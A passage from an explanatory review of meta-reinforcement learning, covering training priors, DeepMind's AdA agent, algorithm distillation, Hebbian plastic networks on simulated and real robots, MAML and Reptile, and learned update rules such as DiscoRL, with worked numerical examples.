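Even a perfectly trained network is optimal only on average over the tasks it trained on, because the training distribution acts as the prior in Bayes' rule. Suppose every training coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, with equal probability. Each head then triples the odds that the coin is the 75% one, and each tail divides them by three. If a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 75% coin are $3^{55-45}$, or about 59,000 to 1, so a perfectly trained network will predict heads with 75% probability. A network trained on coins of every bias would predict about 55%.

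Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this in their bandits. When the two arms' chances of paying always added up to 1 in training, the network learned to treat a loss on one arm as evidence that the other was better. Networks trained this way did worse on bandits with independent arms than networks trained on independent arms did, and networks trained on independent arms did worse when the chances added up to 1. But networks trained on an easy version, in which the arms paid 10% and 90% of the time, did about as well on a hard version, with 40% and 60%, as networks trained on the hard version. The two versions share a rule and differ only in how strong the evidence is.

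Sequence length is also part of the training distribution. Ortega and colleagues warn that a network may fail on sequences longer than those it trained on, because its memory then enters states that training never corrected. In the examples that Mikulik and colleagues plot, networks trained on 20 steps still behaved well at 30.

### AdA: adaptation in a very large range of tasks

The agents in these experiments trained on narrow ranges of tasks, such as bandits of one type or mazes of one size. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a far larger range. Its agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), trained for 100 billion steps at DeepMind and was the largest demonstration of adaptation through memory at the time.

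AdA's tasks come from XLand 2.0, a generator of simulated 3D worlds with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent sees the world through a first-person camera and has a goal, such as getting objects into a certain arrangement. Each task has its own rules about how objects combine. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may disappear and a purple cube may appear. Some tasks hide these rules, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. Each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets but the agent keeps its memory, so a dead end ruins only the current attempt. In training, the agent got between one and six attempts at each task.

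Most randomly drawn tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from. Training therefore used an automatic curriculum, which chooses tasks as the agent improves. One version compared the agent with a policy that does nothing and kept only tasks on which the two scores met certain conditions. A better version kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's reward and the best it could have earned. It measured this gap only on the last attempt, so it favoured tasks where the agent still fell short after having time to adapt. Both versions did much better than random selection. Among the types of memory, a transformer did best, while a plain recurrent network, like those in RL², failed to adapt.

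AdA was tested on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Rewards are not comparable between tasks, so each score is AdA's reward on its last attempt divided by the reward of a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that adapting for a few minutes did as well as fine-tuning, not that the agent played perfectly.

On the first attempt, AdA matched a baseline agent that had trained only on single attempts, so learning to use later attempts had not made it worse at the first one. The baseline was probably not a fixed policy, however. It is described as differing from AdA in how it trained, so if it had the same kind of memory, it could still adapt within its single attempt. With more attempts, AdA's score rose on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came between one attempt and two. On one hand-made task, AdA spent its early attempts trying combinations of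 objects. After finding the right combination, it repeated that more efficiently, and after eight attempts it came close to the fine-tuned agent.

The comparison with people used 30 hand-made tasks outside the training set. Both AdA and the human players improved with more attempts, and AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also rescaled each side's results by its own best score. The comparison is therefore better evidence about speed of improvement than about level of skill. The people solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, something that almost never comes up in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that the people could not, probably because they required difficult movement control.

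Two further experiments show how closely AdA's adaptation depended on its training:

- **The number of tasks.** The researchers compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the larger pool, especially on the tasks where they were weakest. The benefit was greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that large networks overfit more easily to the smaller pool.
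- **The number of attempts.** AdA had trained on at most six attempts, and it did not keep improving beyond 13. When the researchers raised the maximum in training to 24 and lengthened its memory to match, it could go on adapting for more than half an hour. A longer memory without more attempts in training did not help.

AdA could also learn from demonstrations, although it had never trained on any. A fine-tuned agent controlled the first attempt while AdA received the observations. AdA then did better than without the demonstration, but not as well as the demonstrator. Human demonstrations helped a lot in some tasks, but could not make up for missing skills that AdA's training tasks had never required.

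### Learning to adapt from records

RL² and AdA gather their own experience, so their outer loop takes a lot of computation. Two other methods train a transformer on recorded experience instead, much as language models are trained on text. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the record before it. Because the recorded behaviour keeps improving, the transformer can predict the next action well only if it learns how the algorithm improves. In a new task, the transformer then improves through its memory, and it learned from less experience than the algorithm it had copied.

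Algorithm distillation needs training data that records the learning process. When Laskin and colleagues trained an otherwise identical transformer only on expert actions, it did poorly on ten-armed bandits, both in and out of the training distribution. In training, the rewards came mostly from odd-numbered arms, and in the out-of-distribution test they came mostly from even-numbered ones. Algorithm distillation and RL² both coped with the training distribution, but algorithm distillation did better on the test distribution. A likely reason is that the transformer had copied an algorithm with no built-in preference among arms, whereas RL² learns by maximising reward in training, which favours choosing odd-numbered arms from the start.

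The decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, is trained without learning histories. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave a transformer a set of recorded interactions with a task and trained it to predict the best action in a given state. In a new task the record starts out empty, so the transformer spreads its predictions over many actions. It acts on a random draw from those predictions, so it tries several actions, and its predictions narrow as the record grows. Lee and colleagues proved that under certain conditions this is equivalent to posterior sampling, a well-established method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. On bandits, DPT explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, although it wasn't trained to explore.

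However, posterior sampling is not always Bayes-optimal. In the eleven-armed bandit, one arm reveals which arm is best but is never the best arm, so an agent that has learned to pick the best arm would never pull the one that reveals it. RL² can learn to pull such an arm because it trains on the total reward of the whole trial.

Algorithm distillation needs records that run from random to near-optimal behaviour on many tasks, and DPT needs data labelled with the best actions, as Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*. Their method works with mediocre records. It estimates how much better or worse each recorded action was than the usual behaviour of the policy that took it, and gives better actions exponentially more weight in training. In many of their tests it did about as well as DPT without being given the best actions.

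### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has gone beyond bandits and small mazes. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer trained on many navigation tasks often went straight to the reward in a new task after finding it once. Standard Q-learning, a classic algorithm that estimates the value of each action, did clearly worse when trained on the same experience. This was expected, because the transformer had already learned from similar tasks and Q-learning started from scratch. In *LocoFormer* (2025), a single policy controls a variety of real legged and wheeled robots, using a long record of recent experience to adapt to each robot's body and the way it moves.

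*Vintix II* (2026) trained a DPT-type model across ten domains and tested it on 46 unseen tasks. The model averaged more than 75% of the demonstrator's performance in four of the domains, and reached 102% in one of them, a driving simulator. But for these scores it had expert demonstrations in its context, so it had to infer what the expert was doing rather than discover a solution by trial and error. *Vintix II* also ran tests that began with an empty context. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, these tests used new goal positions in familiar tasks.

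Meta-World also has harder versions that test on task families excluded from training, such as manipulating a new kind of object. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these remained difficult for every method it compared, although more varied training environments helped. *METTA* (2026), published seven months later, trained an agent with a much longer memory, which outperformed rival methods on the unseen families by up to about 40% in success rate. The rivals it discusses, TrMRL and ECET, are also adaptive policies but have a shorter effective memory, so the margin is evidence that longer memory helps, not that adaptive policies generalise better than fixed ones.

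## Policies whose connections change during use

RL² and AdA keep their weights fixed after training and adapt through memory. A plastic network adapts by changing its weights while it acts. Each connection follows a plasticity rule, a formula that computes the change in its weight from the activity of the two neurons it joins. These changes require no gradient and often no reward. Training has to find a good rule, an approach Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier proposed in 1991.

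Most of these rules derive from the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 idea that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire.

### The ABCD rule

Much of the recent work on robots uses a more flexible version of Hebb's idea, known as the ABCD rule:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(A\,o_i o_j + B\,o_i + C\,o_j + D).$$

$o_i$ and $o_j$ are the outputs of the sending and receiving neurons, and $\Delta w_{ij}$ is the change in the weight between them. The $A$ term is Hebb's, and depends on both outputs together. The $B$ term depends only on the sender's output, the $C$ term depends only on the receiver's, and the $D$ term is a constant increase or decrease. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the whole change.

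Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.30 and the rule $A = 1$, $B = -0.4$, $C = 0.2$, $D = 0.04$, with $\eta = 0.1$. If the sender's output is 0.5 and the receiver's is 0.8, the four terms are 0.40, −0.20, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.40. Multiplied by $\eta$, this raises the weight by 0.04 to 0.34. If the receiver's output is −0.8 instead, the terms are −0.40, −0.20, −0.16 and 0.04, and the weight falls by 0.072 to 0.228. The network updates every plastic connection this way at every step.

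The formula does not include reward. The network can still react to an injured leg because the injury changes the sensor readings, which changes the activity of the neurons and therefore the weights. Whether the reaction helps depends on the coefficients.

### Searching for rules instead of weights

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave every connection its own values of $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ and $\eta$. Their walking robot had a network with 12,288 connections, so the search had to set 61,440 numbers. They used an evolution strategy, a method that improves a list of numbers by trying random variations of it. If $\mathbf{c}$ is the list of coefficients, one generation of the search changes it by

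$$\Delta\mathbf{c} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\,\big(F_1\,\epsilon_1 + F_2\,\epsilon_2 + \dots + F_n\,\epsilon_n\big).$$

The search makes $n$ copies of the list (500 for the robot) and adds random noise $\epsilon_i$, scaled by $\sigma$, to each. Each copy then controls a network for a whole episode, and $F_i$ is its total reward. The search then moves the list towards the variations that scored well, and $\alpha$ sets how far. If a copy with a slightly higher $A$ on some connection scores 10, and a copy with an equally lower $A$ scores 6, the sum for that coefficient is positive and $A$ goes up.

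The reward therefore guides only the outer loop, and the network never receives it while acting. The weights also start from new random values in every episode, so the search can't store a finished way of walking in them and has to store whatever it discovers in the rules. When Najarro and Risi let the search choose the starting weights as well, training went no faster, and on a car-racing task one run in three got stuck at a low score.

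### A racing car and an injured robot

They compared the plastic network with a fixed one of the same shape, trained with the same evolution strategy. Apart from the plastic connections, neither network had any memory.

In the first test, the network had to steer, accelerate and brake on a new racing track each time, using a view from above. Over 100 tracks the plastic network averaged 872 points, about the same as an agent trained with PPO (865), and the fixed network averaged 711. The plastic network began each track with random weights, so it had to learn to drive during the race. The fixed network had far fewer parameters for the search to adjust, about 93,000 against 457,000, so plasticity may not account for the whole gap. But a version of the rule with only the $A$ term could not solve the task, which suggests that the form of the rule matters.

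The second test used a simulated four-legged robot. During training both networks controlled an undamaged body and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then tested them on a third body, with a damaged left front leg, and recorded how far each robot walked in 1,000 steps:

| Body | In training? | Plastic network | Fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
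| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

On the two familiar bodies, the fixed network went 40 to 50% further than the plastic network. On the unfamiliar body, in every run, the fixed networks fell short of the distance of 100 that Najarro and Risi counted as the minimum for walking. The plastic network still walked, but it covered less than half its usual distance.

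These distances are averages over 100 episodes for the best solutions from a single evolutionary run, and the whole study had only a few runs. The plastic networks also varied a great deal on the unseen body, and some did not generalise. Najarro and Risi suspect that reliable generalisation would need training on many randomly damaged bodies. That would presumably help the fixed network too, since it found one policy that suited both of its training bodies but was never trained on a third.

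Najarro and Risi also stopped the rule partway through an episode and found that the plastic weights needed only 30 to 80 steps to get from random values to good ones. When they set a third of the weights to zero during an episode, the rule rebuilt a working network within a few steps, which a fixed network cannot do.

### Fewer rules, and an important control

With five adjustable numbers for each connection, a policy can easily overfit. Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, made connections share rules, by analogy with the genome, which is far too small to describe every connection in a brain. They started with one rule per connection and repeatedly merged rules that became similar during the search. This cut the number of rules for the walking robot from 12,288 to 384 and made the policy more robust on 30 unseen, slightly altered bodies.

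The merging seems to be necessary. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) found it hard to learn a small set of shared rules from the start. The search can't easily improve a rule before connections have been assigned to it, and it can't assign connections sensibly until the rules work reasonably well. Starting with a rule for every connection avoids this problem.

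As a control, Pedersen and Risi also trained fixed networks with noise added to their inputs, and these did about as well on the altered bodies as the plastic networks. So at least for small changes to the body, some of the apparent benefit of plasticity may come from training under varied conditions, since starting every episode from random weights exposes a plastic network to a lot of variation.

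### Weights that run away

Hebb's idea is unstable because a strong connection makes the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens the connection further. Suppose $\eta A = 0.1$, the other terms are zero, the sender's output is 1, and the receiver's output equals the weight. The weight then grows by 10% per step and reaches about 117 times its initial value after 50 steps. If the receiver's output can't exceed 1, as in most of these networks, the weight grows by at most 0.1 per step, but it never stops growing.

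The usual way to keep the weights from growing is to rescale them after each update. Max normalisation divides every weight in a layer by the largest absolute value, so weights of 0.5, −2 and 1 become 0.25, −1 and 0.5. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) measured the effect on several simulated bodies. On HalfCheetah, a standard two-legged runner, the plain ABCD rule scored 3,370, and adding max normalisation raised the score to 6,385. Without normalisation, the weights kept growing.

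### From simulation to real robots

Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, tested plastic networks on physical robots. The first robot resembles a dung beetle, with six legs and 18 motorised joints. They used an evolution strategy to train three kinds of network to control its walking in a simulator: a plastic network with the ABCD rule and max normalisation, a fixed feedforward network, and an LSTM, which can adapt through its memory. The plastic network and the LSTM each had roughly 22,000 trained parameters. In simulation the three performed similarly, with the LSTM slightly ahead.

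They then put the three best solutions of each kind on the real robot. With the best plastic network, the robot walked at about 7 cm per second. With the feedforward and LSTM networks, it barely left its starting position in 20 seconds. The plastic network also kept the robot's legs still while someone held it in the air, started moving them when its feet touched the floor, and stopped again when someone picked it up, though nobody had trained it to do this.

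The second robot, which resembles a gecko and has 16 joints, trained only in simulation on flat ground. The real robot walked at about 12 cm per second on a flat floor and 6 cm per second over wooden blocks of different heights. It managed about 5 cm per second with one leg locked and about 4 with both front legs locked. The blocks and locked legs were far outside the training conditions, but Leung and colleagues reported these tests only for the plastic network, so we can't tell how well a fixed network or an LSTM would have walked.

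The beetle comparison includes rival policies, but their training put them at a disadvantage. Leung and colleagues deliberately left out domain randomisation, so the simulated body's mass, joints and friction never varied. A feedforward network trained this way can fit itself closely to one simulated body, and the real beetle's weight was less evenly distributed than the simulated one's. The LSTM had the capacity to adapt, but it trained on only one body. In the terms of the epistemic POMDP, training never penalised it for being certain about the environment.

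Leung and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of values that can change during use, which is 4,352 in the plastic network and 120 in the LSTM. They acknowledge that random starting weights may also have helped the plastic network, but point out that the LSTM's memory started from random values too. They also say that a more faithful simulator might have narrowed the gap. Their result is good evidence that plastic networks can transfer from simulation to reality without randomising the robot or the ground, which saves training time and spares engineers from guessing what to vary. It doesn't show that plastic networks beat a memory network trained on varied bodies.

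Leung and colleagues cite *MetaLoco* (Zargarbashi, Di Giuro and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that a recurrent network combined with randomisation generalises best to unseen bodies. *MetaLoco* trained a recurrent network to control four-legged robots, using a version of RL² that leaves out the reward input. Training used 32 bodies with randomly varied proportions and weights. On 40 new bodies, the recurrent network scored higher than a memoryless network trained on the same 32, and higher than a network that received its last 16 observations as input. Its lead over the memoryless network was modest, at 103.8 to 99.2 for the slowest walking speeds and 83.0 to 82.6 for the fastest, but it walked more steadily, with about half as much sideways tilt. It generalised less well when trained on only eight bodies. *MetaLoco* did not test a plastic network, so it does not compare the two approaches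 directly. Leung and colleagues list combining plasticity with randomisation as future work.

### Learning, or just a rhythm?

Dittrich and colleagues repeated the leg-damage test against a stronger baseline, PPO. They trained plastic networks and PPO on an undamaged four-legged body and two bodies with a shortened front leg, then tested them on two unseen bodies with a shortened rear leg. PPO did much better on the three training bodies, but the plastic networks did better on the two unseen ones. Najarro and Risi found the same pattern, but this study used 15 random starting points for the plastic networks. The plastic networks trained for six times as many simulated steps, although the two training methods differ so much that an equal number would not have made the comparison fair.

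Dittrich and colleagues also examined what the changing weights were doing, and their results complicate the idea that plastic networks learn about their environment. With the ABCD rule applied at every step, the weights never settled, but swung back and forth in time with the robot's stride, in a repeating loop known as a limit cycle. When they froze the weights partway through a run on HalfCheetah, the robot could no longer run properly. The weight changes were part of the mechanism that moved its legs, so they could hardly be a record of what it had learned about its body. They conclude that evolution had tuned a coupled rhythm and had not created a meta-learning mechanism.

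Dittrich and colleagues made the weights of plastic networks settle by updating them less often than the network chose actions, and by giving the update rule a running average of recent activity instead of momentary values. The weights then tended to change quickly at the start of an episode and stay at a fixed point afterwards. Freezing the weights made little difference to these networks. In one test, a 50 kg pendulum hit the robot mid-run, which had not happened in training. The weights changed briefly, then returned to almost exactly their previous values.

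The settled version also scored higher on HalfCheetah, at 7,394 against 6,385 for the version that updated at every step. Fixed networks evolved in the same way scored about 3,200 to 3,500, and a recurrent one scored 4,455. PPO scored 9,645 with its usual, larger network, but only 3,723 with a network as small as the plastic one. On the three other bodies, PPO's larger network was well ahead of the plastic networks on Walker2D, about level with the best of them on Hopper and far behind on Swimmer.

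In the leg-damage test, however, every run ended in a limit cycle, even with slower updates and averaging. The better results on unseen injuries therefore came from networks whose weights were oscillating. The advantage is still real, and a rhythm that depends on signals from the legs can adjust when a leg is shorter, much as the beetle's gait started and stopped with its foot contacts. But the adjustment may work only for activities that have a rhythm. Dittrich and colleagues tested only periodic movement, and they note that navigation and handling objects remain open questions. Their networks were also unreliable to train, and 13 of 60 runs on a simulated commercial robot dog never produced a stable gait.

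### Training plasticity by gradient descent

Evolution strategies need a great many trials. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, showed that ordinary gradient descent can train plastic networks instead. They split each connection into a fixed weight $w_{ij}$ and a changing part, $\text{Hebb}_{ij}$, which starts each episode at zero:

$$\text{weight at time } t = w_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}\,\text{Hebb}_{ij}(t),$$

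$$\text{Hebb}_{ij}(t+1) = \eta\, x_i(t-1)\, x_j(t) + (1 - \eta)\,\text{Hebb}_{ij}(t).$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the two neurons. The factor $(1 - \eta)$ makes old changes fade, which prevents runaway growth but erases memories over time. They also used a variant called Oja's rule, which keeps the weights stable without the fading. Gradient descent sets $w_{ij}$, $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\eta$ between episodes. A connection with $\alpha_{ij} = 0$ stays fixed during an episode, so training determines how plastic each connection is. Unlike the networks of Najarro and Risi, this one begins each episode with a trained policy, and plasticity adds to it.

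These experiments compared plastic networks with recurrent networks, so both kinds of policy were adaptive. In a memory test, the network saw a few random patterns and then had to complete one of them from half of its elements. On a reduced version with 50-element patterns, a plastic network with 51 neurons succeeded within about 2,000 training episodes, while an LSTM with 2,050 neurons needed about 500,000 and still made errors. Hebbian networks are known for completing patterns, so this test favoured the plastic network. The plastic network also did better than a recurrent network trained by the method of Wang and colleagues in a maze with a hidden reward. A network whose connections all had to be equally plastic did no better there than the one without plasticity.

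The next step was to let the network control its own plasticity. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, added an output $M(t)$ that replaces the constant $\eta$ in the update:

$$\text{Hebb}_{ij}(t+1) = \text{Clip}\big(\text{Hebb}_{ij}(t) + M(t)\, x_i(t-1)\, x_j(t)\big),$$

where Clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. When $M(t)$ is near zero the connections stay as they are, and when it is negative the change reverses. The model for this is neuromodulation in animal brains, where chemicals such as dopamine regulate how readily synapses change. The network also receives its last reward as an input, so it can learn to make lasting changes only when a reward shows that something is worth remembering.

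In one task, each episode had four new random cues, one of them secretly the target. The network repeatedly saw two cues and had to report whether the target was among them, and it was rewarded for right answers and penalised for wrong ones. Networks with $M(t)$ learned to solve the task within an episode, while plastic networks without it and ordinary recurrent networks failed. $M(t)$ also improved on plain plasticity in the maze. The gains on predicting text were much smaller. In a large LSTM, perplexity, a measure of error at predicting the next word, fell from 62.48 to 61.44. The new cues and reward locations came from the same source as those in training, so these tests show faster learning within the training range but provide little evidence about distribution shift.

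*Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions* (Yaman, Iacca and colleagues, 2019) gives the network coarser feedback. A signal of $+1$ marks desired behaviour and leaves the Hebbian rule as it is, while $-1$ marks undesired behaviour and reverses the rule, so the network strengthens whatever produced a good result and weakens whatever produced a bad one. Each neuron is either on or off, so there are only eight combinations of the signal and the activities of two connected neurons. Each combination can strengthen the connection, weaken it or leave it unchanged, which makes $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible rules, few enough to search thoroughly. However, unlike the walking robots, this network needs something to judge its behaviour during use.

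A network that cannot regulate its plasticity may change too much or too little. *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025) describes a robot controller that adds temporary Hebbian changes to its evolved weights. These changes disappear after use, so the original skills survive. The maximum learning rate is constant. With a high rate, the controller overreacted to minor changes in its surroundings and became unstable, and with a low rate it adapted too slowly to major ones, such as different lighting. The paper proposes a system that detects how much the surroundings have changed, scales the rate to match, and switches plasticity off when nothing has changed. A signal like $M(t)$ could in principle do this, but Miconi and colleagues tried it on cues, mazes and text, not on a robot.

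## Learned starting points and learned update rules

Gradient steps can also change the weights during use, as in ordinary training. Meta-learning can reduce the data those steps need, either by finding good starting weights or by replacing the hand-written update rule with a learned one.

### MAML: a start that is easy to train from

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the best-known method of the first kind, MAML. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on task $i$ with weights $\theta$, which in reinforcement learning is the return with its sign reversed. The inner loop takes one or a few ordinary gradient steps, and the outer loop minimises the loss that remains after them:

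$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

Suppose the network has a single weight $\theta$ and there are two tasks, with losses $L_A = \theta^2$ and $L_B = 4(\theta - 10)^2$. The loss for task A is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and the loss for task B is lowest at $\theta = 10$. Let the inner step size $\alpha$ be 0.1, and start from $\theta = 5$. The gradient for A is 10, so one step moves the weight to 4, where the loss is 16. The gradient for B is −40, so one step moves the weight to 9, where the loss is 4. The total loss after adaptation is 20.

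The outer loop computes how that total would change if the start moved. At the adapted weights the two gradients are 8 and −8. But when the start moves by 1, the adapted weight for A moves by only 0.8 and the one for B by only 0.2, so the outer gradient is $8 \times 0.8 - 8 \times 0.2 = 4.8$. An outer step with step size 0.25 moves the start to 3.8 and cuts the total to about 15.4. With repeated steps, the start settles at $\theta = 2$, where the total after adaptation is 12.8.

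Multi-task training, which minimises $L_A + L_B$ directly, would choose a start at 8. Without adaptation, this start is much better than MAML's, with a total loss of 80 against 260. After one step of adaptation, however, it leaves a loss of 41.6, over three times MAML's. MAML starts near A's solution because a single step on B covers most of the distance to B's solution. A MAML policy may therefore do badly on its first attempt at a task and well on its next.

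In reinforcement learning, the agent plays several episodes with the starting policy and takes a gradient step, and the outer loop then scores the adapted policy on new episodes. The agent therefore needs rewards in the new environment, and its policy stays fixed between gradient steps.

### Reptile

The factors 0.8 and 0.2 in the example come from second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a large network. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, studied methods that leave them out. Their own, Reptile, picks a task, trains on it for $k$ ordinary steps from the start $\phi$ to reach $\tilde\phi$, and then moves the start part of the way there:

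$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \epsilon(\tilde\phi - \phi).$$

With $k = 1$ this is multi-task training, and in the example it settles at 8. With ten inner steps it settles at about 5.3, roughly midway between the two solutions. Nichol and colleagues informally describe a similar start, close to the solutions of all the tasks. In a more careful analysis, they expand the update into a series. One term lowers the average loss, as multi-task training does. Another makes the gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step on a little data also helps on unseen data.

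"On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms" uses sine waves to show how Reptile differs from multi-task training. Each task is a wave of random amplitude and phase, and the network has to predict the whole wave from ten points. The waves average to zero everywhere, so a network trained on the average loss learns only to output zero. A network trained with Reptile also outputs roughly zero at first, but 32 gradient steps on ten points bring it close to the right wave.

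*Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems* (2026) applies Reptile's update to only part of an agent. That part includes the critic, the network that estimates future reward, because the critic's role is much the same in every task.

### How much of the network really adapts?

MAML is meant to produce rapid learning, but it may succeed because the outer loop finds features, the intermediate quantities a network computes from its input, that already suit every task. The inner loop would then need to change little. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* on networks that had to sort pictures into five new classes. After ordinary MAML training, they let only the last layer adapt to each new task. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example of each class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The last layer has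 to adapt because its outputs stand for different classes in each task.

They then removed the inner loop for the earlier layers during training as well, and called this version ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". It matched MAML on image tasks. On three simulated control tasks it did as well or better, scoring 363 to MAML's 170 on one where a two-legged robot must work out which way to run. These tests drew new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, where reusing features should work best. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, which adapts the earlier layers and leaves the last one fixed, beat both MAML and ANIL when the test data came from a different image dataset. Reusing features may therefore limit how far beyond its training tasks a learned starting point can generalise.

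### A network that sets the targets

In a standard algorithm, people write the rule that updates the agent from its experience. DQN, for example, trains a network to predict future reward, and the target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the network's estimate for the next state. A learned update rule replaces such a formula with a second network, which takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs the quantity that the agent trains on. The outer loop adjusts the second network so that agents trained by it earn more reward.

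*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduced MetaGenRL, an early method for learning an update rule for simulated robots. About 20 agents act in their own environments and share one rule, an LSTM that reads each episode backwards, so it processes each action after its consequences. The LSTM outputs a number, and each agent changes its policy to lower that number. A critic then estimates whether the change raised the return, and this estimate is used to adjust the LSTM. To test the rule, Kirsch and colleagues froze it and used it to train a new, randomly initialised agent in a new environment.

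MetaGenRL and RL² were both meta-trained on HalfCheetah and a lunar lander, then tested on Hopper, a one-legged robot that neither had trained on. RL² scored 5. Agents trained by MetaGenRL's rule averaged 2,363, ahead of PPO (1,894) and behind the strongest hand-written algorithm (2,718). RL² could do far better than MetaGenRL on environments it had trained on. After meta-training on HalfCheetah and Hopper, it scored 5,180 on HalfCheetah, against 2,185 for MetaGenRL.

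Kirsch and colleagues attribute the transfer to separating the policy from the update rule. The rule has about 15,000 parameters, against 384,000 in each agent, and it can affect behaviour only through learning, so it has little capacity to memorise a solution. But MetaGenRL's agents trained for a million steps on Hopper, while RL² could adapt only through its memory. The transfer was also uneven. When the lunar lander was the unfamiliar environment, MetaGenRL's agents scored 18 and PPO's scored 187.

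### DiscoRL

Learned update rules became competitive when they were scaled up. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes Learned Policy Gradient, which learned its update rule entirely in toy environments, yet the rule could train agents to play Atari games reasonably well. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a *Nature* article, describes its much larger successor from Google DeepMind.

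A DiscoRL agent outputs its policy along with a set of extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. The learned rule, called the meta-network, supplies the targets for both, so the outer loop can determine what is useful to predict. Some of the resulting predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how random the policy would soon become. Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark, and another, Disco103, on those games plus Procgen and DMLab-30, a set of first-person 3D tasks. They tested both versions on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither discovery set. Across their benchmarks DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms, and it improved as the discovery set grew.

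Later tests by other researchers gave more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used Disco103 to train small networks for 4 million steps. On two tasks outside Disco103's discovery set, they scored below DQN, with 94 points against 188 on a lunar lander and −97 against −82 on Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must swing up quickly. These agents were far smaller than those in DiscoRL's discovery runs and had far less experience, so the results are stronger evidence about small-scale learning than about large-scale learning.

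Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined whether Disco103 copes with a changing environment. The rule has its own recurrent memory, which accumulates throughout an agent's training. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches falling balls, that memory helped the rule handle unfamiliar reward sizes. It learned well with rewards multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, but when Luo repeatedly reset the memory to zero, it failed with multipliers below 1.

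Luo then reversed the effect of the actions partway through training. Disco103 initially appeared to recover better than DQN, leading by 0.52 on a normalised score. But DQN learns from a store of past experience, and its store was full of moves from before the reversal. When DQN had a store of matching size, Disco103 trailed by 0.09, and when Luo emptied DQN's store at the moment of the reversal, Disco103 trailed by 0.32. Disco103's apparent ability to adapt better therefore came largely from how much old data each method kept.

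### Random games and adapting team-mates

Disco103 learned from 103 human-designed games. Gaspard tested whether random neural networks could supply the games instead, training a rule of the same type from scratch on 16 of them. In each game, one random network determines how the state changes and others determine the reward. The finished rule trained better agents than its untrained version on all 26 test games, including six human-designed ones, but it remained behind DQN on those six. On the space-shooting game Space Invaders, three of its five agents nearly matched DQN and the other two did worse than the untrained rule. The rule came from a single discovery run with a small fraction of DiscoRL's experience, so a larger run might narrow the gap.

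Disco103 also learned in environments with one agent, where nothing else was learning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) paired it with team-mates that were also adapting, and compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In the kitchen game Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped room, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in their way less than half as often as MAPPO's did.

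Team scores can also hide a lack of learning. In a navigation task, a Disco103 agent and its partner together improved by 1.07 points over a short training run. When Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the partner's original, untrained policy, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. Either the partner had improved, or the two had learned habits that worked only together. A policy's score in a new environment may therefore depend on the other agents in it.

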